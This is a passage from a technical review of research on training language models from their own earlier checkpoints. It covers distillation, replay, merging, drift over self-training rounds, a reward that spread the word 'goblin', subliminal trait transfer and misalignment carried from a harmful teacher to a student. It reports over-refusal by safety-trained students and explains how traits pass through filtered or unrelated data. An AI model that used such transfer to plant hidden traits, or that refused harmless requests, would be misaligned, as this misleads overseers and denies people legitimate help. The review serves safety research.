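Differences of less than about 0.5 points in the average are within the noise from repeated testing, so with enough replay, a developer who keeps only the previous model can match one who keeps every snapshot. This is a little surprising, because by the fifth stage the student learned logic from a model that had itself retained it through three stages of other training.

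The amount of replay mattered most. With a fixed total per stage, the earlier subjects had to share seven replay steps, and safety got only one step in the whole run. Giving every earlier subject seven steps in every stage fixed this, but the number of replay steps grows quickly with the number of stages. Over 15 stages, it would reach 735, compared with 315 steps for the new subjects. Recovery didn't score higher when it was given as many steps as this version of replay.

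The score on instruction following, the newest subject, was 1.2 points lower with the larger amount of replay than with the smaller amount, and about one point lower after recovery than after sequential training. During recovery, the student starts as a copy of its instruction-following teacher, so that teacher can only preserve the skill while training on the other four teachers changes the weights.

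Merging the experts' weights worked better than any of this training. Qiu used TIES, which finds how each expert's weights differ from the original student's, keeps the largest 20% of the changes, and combines them while resolving conflicts. The merged model averaged 52.3 without further training. This merge required all five experts to be available at the end, but merging them one at a time as they arrived still gave 50.4. The model merged one expert at a time responded safely to only 19.6% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 91.1% for the model with more replay.

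These conditions favoured merging because all five experts came from the same student and their changes to its weights were at most 0.5% of the size of the weights. In Bian and colleagues' experiments, merging the checkpoints of a single run helped less than distillation. On one of the search tests, the best merge that needed no further training scored 43.7%, compared with 42.1% for GRPO and 45.4% for distillation. Merging also requires models with the same architecture, whereas a distillation teacher only has to supply token probabilities over the same vocabulary.

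### When an old teacher undoes progress

Distillation from an old checkpoint doesn't distinguish skills the student has lost from skills it has improved, because the advantage depends only on the two models' probabilities and not on whether a step is correct. Suppose the student now gives a correct step a probability of 0.9, and the old checkpoint gives it 0.3. The advantage is $\ln(0.3/0.9)$, or −1.10, so distillation makes the correct step less likely.

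The usual protection is to choose the prompts carefully. Thinking Machines Lab used the old model only on chat prompts, where it was better, and not on questions about company documents. Dividing prompts by subject is less precise than comparing the two models on each problem, as Bian and colleagues' filters do, because an old checkpoint can be better at some maths problems and worse at others. When they removed the filters, the gain on their two main search tests fell from about 3 points to about 0.5. The filters can't fully protect other skills, because all skills depend on the same weights.

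Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026) measured this conflict in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for role-play, which lowered its average on nine general benchmarks from 53.4 to 30.9. To recover the general skills, they used the original model as the teacher for general prompts and a frozen copy of the role-play model for role-play prompts. The updates from the two teachers mostly pointed in opposing directions, so averaging them cancelled part of each.

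They therefore alternated between three updates from the original model and one from the role-play model. They concentrated on prompts where the student and teacher disagreed most, and doubled the strength of the original model's corrections on them. The general average rose to 49.1, compared with 43.8 for standard distillation from the two teachers, and the role-play score rose from 41.1 to 45.0. Alternating added only 0.4 points to the general average compared with mixing the two kinds of prompt in the same 3:1 proportion. With five general updates for every role-play update, general skills recovered about as well, but role-play started to get worse.

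Restoring a lost ability can also bring back the old teacher's faults. In Qiu's experiments, the safety expert answered only 25% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The model that learned the five subjects in turn answered 95% of them by the end of training. Recovery and the larger amount of replay made the models much better at refusing harmful requests, but those models answered only 16–27% of the harmless questions.

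Two of the three safety benchmarks reward refusal, so the average scores understate this damage. When Qiu gave equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, the ranking changed. Replay averaged 48.5 with the smaller amount and 47.5 with the larger, while recovery from all five snapshots averaged 46.9.

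## How behaviour drifts over rounds and which traits pass between checkpoints

A developer who trains a model on an earlier checkpoint usually wants one skill from it, but the checkpoint's text and labels also reflect the rest of its behaviour. Qiu's student models copied their safety teacher's excessive refusals along with its caution. Some side effects build up visibly over many rounds, and others pass through data that seems unrelated to them.

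### Drift from round to round

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) looked for side effects in loops like STaR. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on problems with known answers and sampled 50 answers to each problem. They then trained the next version either on the correct answers or on pairs of correct and incorrect ones. First-attempt accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or dipped after four or five rounds. For example, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 41.6% to 53.9%.

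Over the same rounds, Mistral 7B's answers became less varied in wording, in meaning and in the equations they used. This happened to wrong answers as well as right ones. Wu and colleagues also took the problems that a later version got right and the first version had missed, and gave the first version up to 64 more attempts. It solved nearly all of them at least once, so the training seems mostly to have made rare successes reliable, as it did with the knights-and-knaves puzzles. (The test means little for multiple-choice questions, where guessing would almost certainly succeed once in 64 attempts.)

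Wu and colleagues then tested models trained on grade-school maths on algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell after training on correct answers alone and rose after training on pairs. But training on pairs also widened the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest levels, measured as a share of accuracy on the easiest. They conclude that the models got better at easy problems at the expense of hard ones. Their measure can't quite establish that, because it can rise even when accuracy improves at both levels. If accuracy rose from 40% to 60% on the easiest level and from 10% to 12% on the hardest, for example, the gap would widen from 75% to 80%.

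A single measure of variety can miss some changes in a model's text. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, trained five models on their own output for eleven generations. Connectives, hedges and dashes became more common, while questions, passives, parentheses and subjunctives became much rarer. Average word length also rose, so a developer who tracked only that would think the writing was getting richer. Training on human text did not produce this pattern.

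Starting each round from the original weights doesn't prevent drift. In *Break Step* (2026), each generation's model was a fresh copy of the base model fine-tuned on 2,100 filtered texts from the previous generation, so only text passed between generations. The models' vocabulary still became less varied, much faster in some models than in others.

When a model also writes its own practice problems, the problems can become repetitive. *R-Diverse* (2026) tracked Qwen3-4B-Base as it trained with R-Zero, a self-play method, and found that its average maths score fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 by the fifth. The paper attributes the drop to problems that repeated earlier ones or tested the same skill in different words. With penalties for both kinds of repetition, the score rose throughout and reached 52.6.

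The training data doesn't always become less varied over rounds. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model was trained on programs that had passed a checker. The number of different working programs per solved task in its training data rose from 2.79 to 4.05, though over very few rounds.

### Favouring its own style

A model that scores its own answers can drift towards whatever it overrates. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found that in a self-rewarding loop, this bias could grow as the model chose the best from more candidates. Suppose a model scores equally good responses with random errors of about one point. The top-scoring response out of four is overrated by 1.0 point on average, and the top one out of 32 by 2.1 points. If the errors also favour a certain style, the next round trains the model to write more in that style. A preference for length may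 be one reason responses kept getting longer in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding models.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the data sets it audited. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often in them as in other responses.

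As the word "goblin" became more common in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, it increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarded rollouts contain the word, developers reuse those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, and the model becomes more likely to write it. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples of the word. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used the word more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI didn't measure how much of this came from the reused rollouts.

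None of these studies compares older and newer judges on the same text. The model that writes the text changes every round, and in the self-rewarding loops the judge changes with it, so the results don't show whether an older judge would slow the drift or add to it.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

The goblins were at least visible in the text. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, a student picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the main experiment as follows:

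1. A teacher model receives an instruction saying that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student fine-tunes on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction.
5. The experimenters ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it chooses cats more often than before.

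Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that offers an explanation. Suppose that the teacher and student start with the same weights $\theta_0$, and that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. The student then trains to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs on those inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs have shifted by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student minimises the squared difference, its first step, with learning rate $\eta$, is

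$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction if that change affects the outputs at all. If the teacher's change was a gradient step towards liking cats, a small enough student step also makes the student like cats more, whatever the inputs are about.

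For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, both zero at first. Its liking for cats is $a$, and the number it writes is $a+b$. Training the teacher to like cats raises $a$ to 0.1, so it writes 0.1. Training a student to write 0.1 raises both its weights equally, to 0.05, which gives it half the teacher's liking for cats. If a different model's liking for cats were $a-b$, learning to write the same number would not change that liking. As *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains, shared initialisation matters because it gives both models the same $J$.

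Checkpoints of one model fit this condition closely. If Friday's model restarts from the base weights and learns from a version trained from that same base, the theorem applies exactly. If it continues from Friday's weights with Monday's checkpoint as the teacher, the two models are still close, and $\Delta_T$ is the change from Friday's weights back to Monday's. The first step then partly reverses what the model has learned since Monday, including changes unrelated to the training prompts. The theorem applies more accurately with a more recent checkpoint, but there is less difference to pass on.

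### Beyond the first step

The theorem covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may not stay aligned with the teacher's change. A teacher that has changed more gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller share of that change.

Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested this in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using the first ten. The student, which started with the same weights, learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It still reached 55.3% accuracy on real digits, where guessing would give about 10%.

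At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's training gradient with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but they were slightly aligned in 78% of steps. Removing this small shared component cut digit accuracy to 10.1% and did not visibly affect how well the student matched the spare outputs. A temporary KL penalty for moving away from the original model only slowed the transfer, and accuracy still reached 49.0%.

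### A grid of teacher and student checkpoints

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how transfer depends on the teacher's and student's checkpoints. They worked mainly with Pythia-160M, a small language model with public checkpoints from throughout its 143,000 pre-training steps. They made a teacher by fine-tuning a checkpoint to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal. The teacher then generated lists of numbers, and they trained a student, starting from the same checkpoint or a different one, on 10,000 of these lists. They compared the student's probability of naming the animal with that of a control student trained on numbers from an unmodified model.

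When teacher and student came from the same checkpoint, transfer was weak for checkpoints from early in pre-training and rose sharply for later ones. The timing of the rise varied between versions of the model. Even the early teachers had near-perfect preferences for the chosen animal, so a lack of preference can't explain the weak transfer.

To find out whether the teacher or the student was responsible, Tang and colleagues paired 13 checkpoints from steps 75,000 to 143,000 in every combination, for 169 teacher–student pairs. Transfer was weak if both checkpoints came from before the sharp rise. When either the teacher or the student was a late checkpoint, transfer generally got stronger as the other's checkpoint got later. The ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one didn't develop together, though. The checkpoint from step 85,000 passed on a preference to later students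 better than it acquired one from any teacher.

A simple formula explained 90–97% of the variation in held-out results across thirteen grids. It multiplies a score for how well the teacher's checkpoint transmits traits by a score for how well the student's checkpoint acquires them, and corrects for how close the two are in training. In an invented example, an early checkpoint scores 0.4 as a teacher and 0.1 as a student, and a late one scores 0.8 and 0.9. Before the correction, transfer would be 0.36 from early to late but only 0.08 from late to early. Weak transfer within the early checkpoint (0.04) would be a poor guide to the risk of using it to teach a later one.

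The asymmetry was clearer when the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied token probabilities. Tang and colleagues ran 33 grids this way, pairing teacher and student checkpoints from step 2,000 onwards. In every grid, teachers from step 2,000 passed a preference for bears to late students, but late teachers, whose own preference was stronger, passed almost none to students from step 2,000. The ability to transmit the preference appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the ability to acquire it appeared between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

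These grids come closest to varying only the labeller's age, because the current student writes the text in every case. Developers also pair an old teacher with a newer student when they recover lost abilities. But step 2,000 is very early in pre-training, and developers usually take their old teachers from much later stages. Tang and colleagues also planted each preference after choosing the checkpoint, so the grids don't measure how much of a checkpoint's natural behaviour passes to its successors.

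### Transfer without shared initial weights

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models, but Tang and colleagues did when they compared many training runs with their controls. The table shows how often a student trained on a teacher's numbers beat every control student, and the median rise in the animal's probability among the students that did.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
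|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successes than chance would produce, so shared initial weights aren't necessary for transfer. They helped a great deal in Pythia when the student learned from sampled numbers. With token probabilities, they gave no consistent advantage, which the theorem alone doesn't explain.

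Training on token probabilities also takes less data than training on sampled text. Most demonstrations with sampled text use tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). When Tang and colleagues trained on token probabilities, a few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 texts.

The experiments are limited because most used a model with 160 million parameters and no training as an assistant, and the traits were simple preferences for animals, trees or colours. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

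### The dispute over low-rank adapters

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The rank sets how many independent directions of change the added weights allow. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named wolves 8.9% of the time when asked for its favourite animal. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it named them 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

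The effect also depended on the prompt. The rank-32 student was trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which tells the model its name and maker. When tested without that prompt, it named wolves only 12.9% of the time. For other animals, switching off the added weights at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect.

Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, replied that the earlier experiments had used one learning rate for every rank. When Feng tuned the rate separately for each rank, low ranks acquired the preference from 10,000 examples, but rank 256 and full fine-tuning did not at any learning rate. With 250,000 examples, every LoRA rank acquired it, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the data grew towards a million. Adding new examples helped more than repeating old ones, since 40 passes over the original 10,000 worked less well than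 two passes over 25,800. In a different set-up using preference pairs, higher ranks produced more transfer, and Feng has no explanation for the reversal.

Tang and colleagues also found transfer in Pythia-160M when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent. LoRA therefore isn't necessary for transfer, though a low rank can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. A developer who trains all of a model's weights on a few thousand outputs from an old checkpoint may see no effect, but that is weak evidence that training on millions would have none. The replies don't refute the finding that transfer depends on the prompt, so a test with the wrong system prompt could miss a trait that appears in normal use.

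### Misalignment from a teacher that only scores

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more serious traits pass to a student that writes all its own text. They fine-tuned a model to give harmful responses in one area, such as medical advice, and used it as the teacher. The student started from the original, well-behaved model and trained on harmless prompts. Another model judged how often the student's responses after training were coherent but unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful.

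Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave such responses 6.7% of the time before training, and its teachers did so 83.3% of the time. The rate rose to 57.6% in students fine-tuned on the teacher's filtered text and to 71.5% in students trained to match its full token probabilities on that text. It also rose to 67.2% with on-policy distillation, in which the student never trained on the teacher's text and the teacher only scored the tokens that the student had chosen.

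One possible explanation is that the student occasionally wrote something harmful and the teacher reinforced it. To test this, Askin and colleagues removed misaligned responses before each update, which left 80–85% of the samples. After the same number of passes, the misalignment rate was the same as without filtering.

The choice of prompts affected how much misalignment passed from teacher to student. With maths problems instead of general prompts, on-policy distillation raised the misalignment rate to only 24.5%, despite using over six times as many samples per pass. The rate still reached 21.8% when a misaligned teacher supplied token probabilities for the correct reference solutions to those problems.

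They also separated the writer from the judge, using Qwen3-14B and two misaligned models, one trained on harmful medical tutoring and the other on harmful sports summaries. The table gives the student's average misalignment rate over four kinds of test prompt.

| Model that supplied the probabilities | Model that wrote the text | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 52.8% |
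| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 51.7% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 12.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 16.4% |

Changing the labeller had a large effect, while changing the writer had little. If the same is true of checkpoints, training on scored text would pass on mainly the traits of the checkpoint that scored it, so using an earlier checkpoint to score a later one's text would bring back the earlier one's traits. A checkpoint saved before safety training could then be a risky teacher even for maths, though Askin and colleagues didn't test that case.

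### What filtering can and can't remove

Filtering works best on habits that developers can see and name. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI also had to add an instruction to its coding tool. Its search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so even filtering for single words required some judgement.

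A filter can't remove a trait carried by the statistics of otherwise acceptable text. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal, but such changes aren't a dependable defence. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a teacher's lists with a random one, preserving only how often each number came first, and 40–92% of the transfer survived in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo.

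Token probabilities can carry a trait even if the text shows no sign of it. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, then repeated the training with animal names excluded from the loss. Transfer fell sharply, but some remained when teacher and student came from the same model. They couldn't rule out that related words had caused the remaining transfer.

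It's also hard to know which trait to look for, and checking only for the teacher's known preference would miss much of the change. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers with 30 different preferences in each category, such as colours or cities. In 75% of 900 tests, the student's preference for some other option rose more than its preference for the teacher's. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

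Sampled answers can miss a trait too. In one of Feng's runs, the student almost never named cats for the first thousand steps, although the probability it gave to the word rose throughout. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that students' activations shifted in the teacher's direction even when their answers showed no sign of the trait.

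Kitkana and Arora's method of removing the shared gradient component stopped transfer almost completely, but it requires knowing the trait in advance. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* states that no one can yet reliably predict which traits a given training process will pass on. Testing the teacher for a trait only partly indicates how much of it the student will acquire. When Tang and colleagues wrote a teacher's training documents in the first person instead of the third, the teacher's preference became stronger but less of it reached the student.

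Changing the labeller can reduce misalignment even when filtering the text does not. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with a well-behaved teacher, without filtering any of the text. Misalignment fell close to its original level whether the students learned from the teacher's text, its full probabilities or its scores for their own tokens. The teacher could restore alignment even when it supplied probabilities for the same harmful responses that had caused the misalignment.
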